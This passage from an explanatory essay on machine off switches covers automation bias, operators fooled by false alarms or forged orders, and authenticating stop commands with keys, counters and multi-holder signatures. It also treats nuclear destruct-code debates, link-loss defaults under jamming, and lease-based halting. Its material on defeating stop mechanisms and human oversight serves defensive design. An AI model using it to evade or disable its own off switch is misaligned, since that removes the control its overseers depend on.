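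Another Patriot unit later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles. Friendly aircraft were the targets in two of the 11 US engagements, or 18%. Because an operator sees the alarms, that figure matters when deciding whether to believe one, rather than the rate of mistaken engagements per sortie, which was only about one in 20,000.

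The board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic, which is appropriate for a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley of the US Army Research Laboratory reports that earlier tests had shown the Patriot system misclassifying aircraft, but that operators' training had not covered the problem. Crews practised routines more than judgment, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. A general who asked for the research complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they largely did what the Army had trained them to do. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*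 (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' skill at keeping track of everything else in the air.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's advice. It can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because no alarm has sounded.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested the first kind of error on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all aged 25 or under and had some university education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, the participant then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

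In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For only the rounds in which it was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, as estimated with the researchers' statistical model.

The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions.

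This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and took the test three years later, in 2025. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%, although the difference in test results remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they take as a sign of distrust. The figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include many people who had no reason to switch, as their first answer was already correct. The design made the AI right only about half the time.

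*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The effect was weak or absent when specialists did realistic versions of their own work, and several of the studies that found it used online workers with little stake in the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. An operator who can approve with one click but must write a justification to object is in a similar position.

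The cadet experiment did not test whether people fail to act when no alarm sounds. That error may matter more for an off switch, because a person waiting for an alarm may never consider stopping the machine.

Teaching people to distrust machines would not solve the problem. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode the identification under extreme stress.

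### Supervising several machines at once

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, asked 23 people to guide simulated self-driving cars through roadworks. Between one and four cars sent requests for help at the same moment, and the participant had two minutes to deal with all of them. As the number of cars grew, participants missed more requests and left cars waiting longer. On a 20-point scale, they rated their own workload at an average of 5.50 with one car and 9.54 with four.

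The controls mattered almost as much as the number of cars. Average workload was 6.06 when participants chose from paths that the system suggested and 9.74 when they drew the path with a mouse. With four cars, participants also missed many more requests when drawing. They were novices, but the task was easy in other ways because the simulation had no radio delay and the cars avoided collisions by themselves, so a neglected car held up traffic instead of crashing.

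A sudden increase in the number of machines can be a problem in itself. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding two or four drones from one clip to the next had no clear effect on accuracy. When the number jumped by eight or more, people tended to do worse than with the same number of drones and no jump.

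One person can manage much larger groups if they don't have to direct each machine. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied field exercises at US Army training sites in which one commander supervised more than 100 ground and air robots. According to Oregon State University, the commander chose from a set of "plays", as a quarterback does, and made small adjustments. IEEE Spectrum reports that commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time in a particularly hard exercise.

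Three percent of an hour is less than two minutes, but those minutes probably aren't randomly distributed. A commander is most likely to be overloaded when several things go wrong at once, which is also when a robot is most likely to need stopping. And choosing a play for 100 robots is a different task from noticing that one of them is about to hurt somebody.

### Deceiving the operator

An attacker who can't reach the switch can target its operator instead. The attacker can cause a failed stop by feeding the operator normal readings while a danger grows, or a false stop by faking a danger. The Tornado's silent transponder was an accident, but an enemy who could block friendly aircraft's replies might deliberately create the same appearance of a threat.

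Kahn and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how often an attacker might fool an operator, although its false advice was not an attack. If a false recommendation fools a trained person 8% of the time, ten independent attempts have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance could be lower if operators grow suspicious after the first few attempts, or higher if they are tired or unable to check the recommendation themselves.

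An attacker who forges an order relies on the operator to obey it. The false radio-stop signals in Poland acted directly on the trains' brakes, whereas an operator who receives a suspicious order can call the supposed sender. But the call takes time, and if little time is allowed, the operator must either obey an order that may be false or miss the deadline.

Repeated false alarms are a slower way to attack the operator. Suppose stopping a plant costs 10,000 dollars and ignoring a real danger costs 1 million. Based on these costs, the operator should stop the plant whenever an alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real. If an attacker triggers more than 99 false alarms for every real one, stopping every time costs more on average than ignoring them all. People would probably start ignoring alarms well before that point.

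The best protection is to treat a run of false alarms as a possible attack and find the cause before anybody turns the alarm down. A second sensor that works on a different principle also helps, because the attacker has to fool both.

An enemy can also make people decide badly just by attacking them. On 22 December 2024, a US carrier group in the Red Sea was under fire from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones and had reports of more drones in the air. Its cruiser USS Gettysburg then fired on two of the group's own F/A-18s as they returned. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other.

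The Navy's investigators blamed the captain most, calling the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense (2025) reported that they also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and failing to spot warning signs or voice concerns. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes their finding that the captain had lost track of the situation and that his team "was unable to help him regain it". The captain had formal authority to stop the firing but did not see the need, and nobody else on the ship prevented it.

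The same kind of mistake happened in March 2026, when Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that all six crew members survived. The cause was still under investigation when Ryan wrote.

### When a veto is only nominal

Militaries often reassure the public that there is a "human in the loop". Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Pentagon should stop using the phrase as a test. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that it sets no minimum standard for what the person contributes, and that whether someone is in the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only supervises it if the loop covers just speed and distance. DiNapoli would judge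 weapons by whether people have "meaningful human control", which they can exercise during development as well as at the moment of attack.

The Patriot case supports this criticism. The crew could have held fire, but everything on the display and in their training indicated that they should shoot. A person who is free to object adds very little protection without a practical way to discover a reason to object.

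The reply is that organisations can make a veto real by training people better and limiting their workload. The cadets' results are at least consistent with better training working. On workload, *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating drone operations, notes that US civil rules already bar one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver.

Designers can also improve the interface. Wang and colleagues had 18 people monitor a simulated car or drone. A vest that vibrated on the side a hazard was coming from raised their self-rated awareness without adding to their workload, but such ratings partly measure confidence. The participants also did not have to stop the car or drone.

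Interface changes can also have drawbacks. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that when an AI gave clinicians advice only in selected cases, automation bias did less harm but false negatives increased. With an off switch, a false negative would be a danger that nobody stops. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisation first and interface design second, which fits the military cases. A better interface would not have supplied the communications equipment the Patriot battery lacked, or made the Gettysburg's crew speak up.

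The reply seems right where a person has minutes to decide and some independent way to check the machine. It fails where the person has only a second or two, because training and good displays can't give them more time. Such systems need an automatic stop, or limits that people set beforehand. Even where the remedies would work, organisations may not maintain them. The Gettysburg's crew over-relied on its technology nearly 20 years after the Defense Science Board had called for more human control of Patriot.

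A record of approvals does not show whether an operator would veto a wrong recommendation. If an operator has approved 1,000 recommendations in a row, the machine may have been right every time, or the operator may have stopped looking. An organisation can find out by planting recommendations it knows are wrong during drills and counting how many the operators reject before the deadline.

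## Proving that a stop order is real

A drone or a missile has to judge whether a stop order is genuine from the message alone, usually in a fraction of a second. The Polish trains made no such check. A proper check has to establish that the order came from someone entitled to send it, that nobody altered it on the way, and that the sender meant it for this machine at this moment.

The US Air Force lost a $45 million Global Hawk drone in March 1999 because an order reached the wrong machine. The drone was on a simulated mission when it rolled onto its back and dived into the California desert. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* reports that it had shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral. More than 100 miles away, a team preparing for another Global Hawk test was trying out the command that ends a flight. The signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada,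 according to FlightGlobal. The rules required teams to coordinate radio frequencies only within a single training area, and Nellis was in a different area from the drone's home range.

### How a device checks an order

Suppose a company wants to be able to ground any of its delivery drones. Before drone 17 leaves the factory, the company stores a long random number in it, the secret key, and keeps a copy. A stop order then works like this:

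1. The operator's computer writes the order: "drone 17, stop, order number 58".
2. The computer feeds the order and the key into a mathematical function, which produces a short string called a message authentication code. Changing one character of the order gives a completely different code, and nobody without the key can work out the right one.
3. The computer transmits the order and the code. The order can travel in the open, because the aim is to prevent forgery and not to keep the order secret.
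4. The drone runs the same function on the order it received, using its own copy of the key. If the result differs from the code in the message, the drone ignores the order.
5. The drone checks that the order names drone 17 and that 58 is higher than the last order number it accepted.
6. The drone records 58 as the new highest number and goes to its safe state.

The order number protects against replay. An eavesdropper who recorded yesterday's stop order can resend it with a valid code, but the drone rejects any order number it has already received.

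A timestamp can serve a similar purpose to a counter if the drone rejects any order more than, say, ten seconds old. A counter needs no clock, but an attacker who blocks an order can deliver it hours later, since its number is still unused. The time limit prevents such late delivery but requires an accurate clock. If the drone's clock runs a minute fast, every genuine order looks a minute old and the drone ignores it.

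If several drones share a secret key, an enemy who captures one and extracts the key can forge orders to all of them. Giving each drone its own key limits the forgery to that drone. With digital signatures, the operator signs the order with a private key, and the drone holds only the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Taking the drone apart therefore doesn't help a forger. However, signatures make messages longer and take more computing.

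Test ranges were slow to adopt codes of this kind. *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) describes the older American equipment, which ended a flight on receiving three radio tones in a simple sequence. A stronger version used an eleven-character pattern of tones but no encryption. After the Global Hawk crash, the Air Force and NASA began work on a digital system with a shared-key cipher. The study started in April 2000, and NASA's Dryden centre had its first version ready for operations in March 2010. A year later, it had supported about 80 ground and flight tests without a failure, which is good evidence of reliability but not of resistance to a determined attacker.

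Authentication also doesn't prevent mistakes by the rightful sender, because a destruct command sent by accident from the operators' own equipment will still carry a valid code. NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001) describes a target missile that destroyed itself about 55 seconds into its flight from Alaska, while controllers were trying to hand its destruct receiver over from a transmitter on the ground to one on an aircraft.

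### Stolen, lost and revoked keys

A valid code proves that somebody used the right key, but not who used it. A thief who copies the key can therefore stop the machine at will, and the owner may not notice the theft beforehand because the original is still there. If the owner loses the only copy, they can no longer stop the machine. Spare copies protect against loss, but each one gives thieves another chance to steal the key.

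An owner who discovers that a key has been stolen will want to revoke it, which means telling every device to reject it. A device that is out of contact will miss the instruction and keep accepting the thief's orders.

The revocation must be authenticated too. If the stolen key can sign revocations, the thief can revoke the owner's other keys and lock the owner out. A common precaution is a separate master key, which the owner keeps offline and uses only to replace working keys. The owner should also confirm that a device has the new key before revoking the old one, or the device may have no key that the owner can use.

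Keys that expire automatically limit how long a thief can use a stolen one, without anyone having to send a message. But if a key lasts 24 hours and a device goes two days without contact, nobody can stop the device on the second day because the key has expired.

### Requiring several key holders to agree

Nuclear forces guard against bribed or rogue individuals by dividing the job of using a weapon between people. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) explains that under a "two-person rule", two people may have to make simultaneous movements or each enter part of a code. It distinguishes authority, the legal right to give an order, from ability, the physical means to carry it out. Dividing the ability makes it more likely that a weapon is used only on the order of someone with the authority.

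Cryptography can let any m of n key holders issue a stop order together. The device can store a public key for each holder and require m valid signatures on the same order. Alternatively, designers can split one secret key into n shares, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

For two holders out of three, the method needs only a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. The designer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

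y = 7 + 3x

The holders receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off the key where x = 0. A single holder learns nothing about the key, because lines through one point can cross x = 0 at any height. Real systems use enormous numbers and do the arithmetic with remainders. Rebuilding the key briefly puts all of it on one computer, where malware could copy it. Having each holder sign the stop order separately avoids this risk.

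The choice of m has a large effect on both kinds of error. Suppose there are three holders. For each one, there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls the key and a 5% chance that the holder is unavailable in an emergency, and all these events are independent. If two must agree, a false stop requires at least two compromised keys:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

A genuine stop fails if at least two holders are unavailable:

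3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.73%

| Holders who must agree | Chance that an attacker can cause a false stop | Chance that a genuine stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 2.97% | 0.0125% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.73% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 14.3% |

Requiring two of the three holders to agree, instead of one, makes a false stop about a hundred times less likely, but a genuine stop then fails in about one emergency in 138 instead of one in 8,000. Requiring all three would leave the machine running in one emergency out of seven. That would be reckless for a machine that is about to hurt someone, though it might be tolerable if a false stop were the greater disaster. Requiring more holders also makes it easier for an attacker to prevent a stop, because silencing one holder is enough when all three must agree.

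These figures are too optimistic because they assume that failures are independent. If all three holders keep their keys on the same brand of hardware, and there is a 0.5% chance of a flaw that exposes every key, the two-of-three false-stop risk rises from 0.03% to about 0.53%. The holders can also all become unreachable at once, for example if the emergency has knocked out the phones.

### Why nuclear missiles have no destruct command

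When the United States test-fires a missile, a range safety officer can destroy it by radio if it strays. Civilian space launches have similar protection. According to the National Academies, ending a flight always means cutting off propulsion, and sometimes also breaking up the vehicle to scatter its fuel before it hits the ground. Operational nuclear missiles have no such system. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) states that nobody can recall or deactivate one after launch.

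The usual explanation is that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, refused to have destruct devices on operational missiles because the Soviets might trigger them. Allen and Levin take this from *Command and Control*, a history by the journalist Eric Schlosser, and quote a passage describing SAC's fear that the Soviets would find a way to detonate all the missiles in midflight. Schlosser also quotes General Thomas Power, an early head of SAC, who said that a recall or self-destruct device would create a "fail-disable potential" for enemy agents.

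Reporting from the time broadly supports this. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990) reports that both the Air Force and Navy objected to destruct devices because an adversary might use them to neutralise an American strike, but it does not say when SAC first refused them.

Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, looked for an official study of the question for his paper *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). He searched the archives of the Air Force and several defence contractors, and asked former officials including the former defence secretary Robert McNamara, but found no such study. The services may have been right, but they seem to have reached their view without a study that outsiders could examine.

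Frankel also pointed to a 1971 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to make "every effort" to render harmless or destroy any nuclear weapon it launched by accident. Nearly twenty years later, the United States still had no means of doing either to a weapon in flight.

### Frankel's design

Frankel's system has five steps. It detects an unauthorised launch, relays the information to a control centre, gets a decision to abort, sends the destruct signal, and keeps the countries concerned informed in real time.

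Infrared satellites would detect ballistic missiles by their exhaust. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for that, so each would carry a small transmitter to announce its launch after a delay, to avoid revealing the launch site. Only people with the authority to launch could decide to abort, and if that authority passed down the chain of command, the power to abort would pass with it. Frankel calculated that a satellite transmitter of about 12 watts in high orbit would be strong enough to send the abort signal, even if it had to send 50 different codes six times each within ten minutes.

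Disarming the warhead would be the cheapest way to carry out the order, but the country in the missile's path might retaliate unless it could see that the weapon was gone. Because a conventional explosion could be faked, Frankel considered setting off the warhead itself at very low power near the top of its path, where that country's instruments could detect the X-rays. A cruise missile could instead turn away towards an ocean or the North Pole and climb to where radar could detect it more easily.

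The destruct code is a random string of 32 ones and zeros that matches a string stored in the missile. There are about 4.3 billion such strings, and a computer could broadcast them all in seconds, so the missile accepts only a few attempts and receives signals only for short periods. The chance of guessing correctly is the number of attempts allowed divided by the number of possible codes. With 100 attempts, that is about one in 43 million.

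Frankel would also change the codes regularly, in case a spy had copied one. The missile generates a new code and has to send it to the control centre over a line that an enemy may be tapping. To hide the code, both ends hold a one-time pad, a second random string that they use once and then throw away. The missile's equipment compares the code with the pad position by position, and writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ:

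| | |
|---|---|
| New code | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| Pad | 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| String sent | 0 1 0 0 1 1 |

The centre compares the string it receives with its own pad in the same way and recovers the new code. An eavesdropper learns nothing, because 010011 could stand for any six-digit code. But the pad doesn't protect against tampering. If someone changed a digit in transit, the centre would end up with a code that the missile would reject, so the exchange also needs a message authentication code or a similar check.

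Espionage is harder to rule out. Frankel suggested storing the codes at separate sites, so that no single theft could expose the whole arsenal, or splitting each code among m sites so that rebuilding it took pieces from n of them. But McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told Frankel that a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all.

Frankel proposed a "disable code" that would permanently switch off the missile's destruct receiver. The receivers would stay active in peacetime and during a crisis. Once leaders had made an irreversible decision to launch, they could send the disable code, and any destruct codes the enemy had stolen would be useless.

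This addresses SAC's fear directly, but it creates a second secret to protect. A rogue commander who had the disable code could launch a missile that nobody could destroy, so Frankel would keep the code high in the chain of command. He also would not send it to missiles launched on warning of an attack, because leaders would want the roughly 20 minutes of flight to find out whether the warning was real. Those missiles would still be vulnerable to stolen destruct codes.

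Frankel also addressed the objections of retired submarine commanders, who disliked anything that made weapons more complicated and less reliable. Critics might also say that a president could "play chicken" by launching missiles and intending to destroy them later. Frankel thought 40 years of nuclear history made that unrealistic, but this is weak evidence, because no president in those years could destroy the missiles after launch.

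Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, took up the cause in 1990, arguing that a country trying to build a missile shield in space could surely work out how to secure a radio link. The physicist Peter Zimmerman told the Los Angeles Times that it was still unclear whether anyone could do this without compromising the missiles' security.

The Pentagon then studied destruct devices for all intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles and for cruise missiles, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). The review identified five options, but what it recommended is not public.

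Allen and Levin, a retired Marine general and a technology executive, argue that officials have underestimated modern security. Crews could load the codes into a missile just before launch, so an enemy who had the whole design would still lack the codes. They are probably right that a well-designed radio link would be extremely hard to forge. But their proposal assumes that nobody has tampered with the missile's chips, which is harder to guarantee, and an enemy who couldn't forge a signal would still try to bribe or rob the people who held the codes.

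### Locks before launch and the "always/never" dilemma

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting PALs to its weapons overseas in the 1960s.

PALs control a weapon before use, which makes them easier to secure than a destruct command. There is usually time to re-enter a mistyped code, and no signal has to reach a missile in space. If the code never arrives, the weapon stays locked, whereas a missile that never receives its destruct code flies on. A thief would also need the weapon itself to use a PAL code, but could use destruct codes from a distance.

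In 1990 the Navy was the only American service without permissive action links (PALs), which it argued were unnecessary and would weaken deterrence. Frankel found that retired submarine commanders, if forced to choose, leaned towards destruct devices over PALs, because a destruct device would not prevent a commander from firing. The government chose the locks, and according to NTI, the Navy's ballistic missile submarines had coded control devices by 1996 or 1997.

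A secret code gives little protection if everyone knows it. Minuteman, America's main land-based missile, had a coded switch in its underground launch centres that crews had to turn before they could fire. Bruce Blair (2015), who had served on a launch crew, says that until 1977 the code was 00000000 and every crew knew it. He was replying to a document in which the Air Force told Congress that crews had never used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman.

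Blair's evidence is strong. A 1973 manual says the code switches will normally be set to eight zeros, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. SAC's own history for 1977 describes removing the code from the launch centres, so that crews would have to receive it with a launch order. SAC made the change so that one crew member could sleep on duty.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (Feaver, 2017), he explains that nuclear weapons must always be available when a president orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that help with one requirement can harm the other. A destruct command could stop an unauthorised missile, but an enemy who learned to trigger it could also stop an authorised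 one.

A destruct command can undermine the "always" requirement, that weapons work whenever they are ordered to, even if the command has no real weakness. Feaver points out that adversaries have a powerful incentive to strike first if they believe they can make the arsenal unusable. An enemy that wrongly thought it had stolen the destruct codes could therefore start a war. This is a better argument against destruct commands than the risk of a lucky guess, and stronger cryptography reduces the danger only if the enemy knows how strong the cryptography is.

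Feaver also warns of a "paradox of control", in which tight restrictions lead people to find workarounds that their superiors may not know about. Blair says launch crews slept on duty for years, in breach of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force knowingly ignored the practice.

### When the cryptography wears out

A device may outlast the cryptography inside it. The Minuteman III missile, for example, is about fifty years old. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found flaws in cryptography that the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start.

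The companies did not name the algorithms. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Even so, they are moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. They had planned to take several more years. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat".

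The announcement does not show whether any particular off switch is at risk. But an attacker who can forge the signatures a switch accepts can stop the machine as easily as its owner can. Companies can update their servers in months, whereas a drone with its signature check built permanently into a chip would need a new chip.

Moving to post-quantum methods once may not be enough. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. Anthropic found the attack with its Claude Mythos Preview model. No system in use was affected, but a device built around HAWK alone would have had to be replaced again.

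Designers have to make both the key and the algorithm replaceable from the start. Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, warns that adding security after deployment costs more and sometimes can't be done. Her example is Spectre, a family of processor flaws made public in 2018. Software patches did not fully fix them, and replacing the hardware was impossible because every chip then on sale had the same problem. Even routine work on America's 400 land-based nuclear missiles is awkward, because a missile under maintenance may not be available for its targets. Planners typically schedule this work about 45 days ahead.

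Replacing a signature algorithm by radio is also difficult because the device must authenticate the update. If the old signature scheme has failed, an attacker can sign a false update and install a new key that only the attacker holds. The maker can prepare for this by storing in the device a second public key that is based on different mathematics and reserved for updates. Or it can require a technician to make the change by hand, which is practical for one power station but not for 10,000 drones.

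Frankel's random codes and one-time pads would stay secure after a mathematical discovery of this kind, because their secrecy doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. But someone would have to deliver fresh pads to every missile field and guard them until they were used.

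## What the system does when it hears nothing

Authentication lets a device check whether an order is genuine, but the device also needs a default action for when no order arrives. If a drone has received nothing for a minute, its antenna may be broken, a jammer may be blocking the signal, or its operator may not have sent anything.

Engineers can rule out the last possibility with a heartbeat, a short message that the operator's equipment sends at regular intervals even when there is nothing to report. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) describes how networked computers monitor each other this way. If one computer's heartbeat is overdue, the others mark it as suspect, and after repeated missed heartbeats they treat it as crashed. This can be wrong, because telling a failed process from a slow one is "impossible", according to *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model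 for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022).

The designer has to decide how long a silence counts as link loss. *Robust Failure Detection Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems* (2009) describes the choice of timeout as a trade-off, in which a detector can suspect a working process or miss a crashed one. If a drone expects a heartbeat every second, each with a 5% chance of being lost, and declares the link lost after one miss, it raises a false alarm about every 20 seconds. Waiting for three misses in a row reduces this to about one every two hours and 20 minutes, and waiting for five to about one every 39 days. These figures hold only if losses are independent, but a hill or a jammer blocks many heartbeats in a row.

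A receiver can measure the noise on its channel, and a sudden rise suggests jamming. Designers could use this to keep a drone flying through jamming but make it land after a fault. An attacker who knew the rule could force the drone to land by destroying the operator's transmitter, because the quiet channel would look like a fault.

### What each default gives a jammer

The link-loss default is what the designers programmed the system to do once it registers the link as lost. An adversary who can jam the link gains something different from each default.

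| Default | After an innocent fault | What a jammer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The mission goes on, but nobody can stop it | The owner cannot recall the aircraft |
| Hold | The aircraft circles and waits for the link | A predictable target that is using up its fuel |
| Return | The aircraft flies home, if it can navigate | The mission ends, and the aircraft may lead the enemy to its base |
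| Land | The aircraft comes down nearby, perhaps somewhere unsafe | A chance to capture it intact |
| Disarm | The weapon cannot explode, but may still fall on someone | The jammer's own side is safe from the warhead |
| Self-destruct | The owner loses the aircraft, and debris falls | A kill without firing a shot |

Designers can combine several of these responses. An aircraft might hold for five minutes in case the link comes back, then fly home, and land early if it runs short of fuel. This works well for ordinary dropouts, but it only delays the end of the mission if a jammer keeps transmitting. The War Zone's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* criticizes both holding and returning for this reason.

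To return, the aircraft must also know where it is, and a jammer may be blocking satellite navigation as well as the control link. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026), a report based partly on interviews in Kyiv, reports that drone users say "GPS is dead" in contested areas.

The best default depends on what the drone is used for. A company delivering parcels over a city should accept that a vandal with a jammer can ground a few drones, because a drone that nobody can call down is worse. An army attacking a defended position will usually prefer its drones to continue, because otherwise the defenders could stop them with just a jammer.

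### Aircraft that kept flying

A default can also fail. On 5 December 1956 the US Air Force launched a Snark, an early jet-powered cruise missile, from Cape Canaveral in Florida. It was supposed to fly towards Puerto Rico and come back. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day They Lost the Snark* (2004) reports that it drifted eight miles off course for every 100 miles it flew and stopped responding to steering commands. A safety officer in the Bahamas sent the destruct signal, which had no effect. Stations further along the route also failed to destroy the missile, including the last one, where staff said four men took turns at the destruct controls.

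Fighters took off too late to catch the Snark missile, which was last seen off Venezuela, heading for Brazil. The Air Force later found that the voltage in the missile's main electrical circuit had dropped too low to switch the destruct system to its emergency battery. Low power therefore disabled the only means of stopping the missile, whereas a loss of power on the factory press applies the brake. Later Snarks had a second power circuit.

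The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, had a program that was supposed to make it return if it lost contact with its operators. On 2 August 2010, operators in Maryland lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off, and the helicopter flew some 20 miles the wrong way into restricted airspace around Washington, according to FlightGlobal (2010). The Navy blamed a software anomaly. A spokesman said the return "did not happen as planned", according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station, so the aircraft could evidently still receive orders.

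An Army Shadow, a surveillance drone with a 20-foot wingspan, flew much further when it lost its link soon after launch from Fort Huachuca, Arizona, on 31 January 2017. Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* reports that the Army searched nearby, found nothing, and wrongly concluded that the drone had probably disintegrated. It turned up in a tree outside Denver nine days after launch, having flown an estimated 630 miles.

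The Shadow's software could send it back to its launch point, so the return program may have failed. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on drone policy, thought the drone had probably kept going in the direction it was last pointed. The radar track complicates this explanation because it shows a sharp turn north in New Mexico.

None of these cases shows any sign of an enemy. They are a poor guide to how often defaults fail, because a drone that loses its link and comes home does not make the news. Scharre said that losing a link is not unusual and that designers allow for it. But a default that runs only in emergencies is rarely used in normal operation, so operators need to test it by deliberately cutting the link. If the default fails, the only option left may be to shoot the drone down. In September 2009 the US Air Force had to take down one of its own Reaper drones in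 Afghanistan, according to Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010).

### Permission to continue as a timed lease

Under permission to continue, the system halts after a long enough silence, so the designer has to decide how long each permission lasts. Computer scientists call a time-limited permission a lease. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed it as a way to keep copies of a file consistent across a network. A server lets a workstation use its own copy of a file for, say, ten seconds without checking back. If somebody wants to change the file and the workstation does not answer, the server waits for the ten seconds to end before making the change.

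If an off switch works by lease, the owner can stop the machine by not renewing the lease, and knows that the machine will halt by a certain time even if no message gets through.

The machine needs a working clock. Gray and Cheriton note that a computer whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease after it has expired. The machine's clock and the lease issuer's clock need not agree on the time of day, because the lease can state its length instead of an expiry time, but the designer must know how far the clocks might drift. A clock that runs 1% slow stretches a 47-minute lease by about half a minute, and a stopped clock would let the machine run forever.

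A short lease causes false stops whenever the link drops for a while. A long one lets a dangerous machine run on when a stop order cannot reach it. To find the best length, T, suppose that:

- outages begin at a rate of λ per hour and last μ hours on average;
- each false stop costs F;
- occasions when a stop is needed but blocked arise at a rate of r per hour;
- each of these costs D for every hour the machine keeps running.

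Suppose also that the lengths of the outages follow an exponential distribution, in which an outage that has already lasted ten minutes is no closer to ending than one that has just begun. The chance that an outage outlasts the lease is then e^(−T/μ), and the average cost per hour is

λF × e^(−T/μ) + rDT

Making the lease slightly longer reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two effects balance:

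T = μ × ln(λF / (μrD))

If this comes out negative, the best lease is zero, and the machine should stop as soon as the link breaks.

Consider a machine that loses its link once every ten hours (λ = 0.1), for 12 minutes on average (μ = 0.2). A false stop costs 1,000 dollars. A needed stop is blocked once every 1,000 hours (r = 0.001), and the machine then does 10,000 dollars' worth of damage an hour. The formula gives

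T = 0.2 × ln(100 / 2) = 0.78 hours

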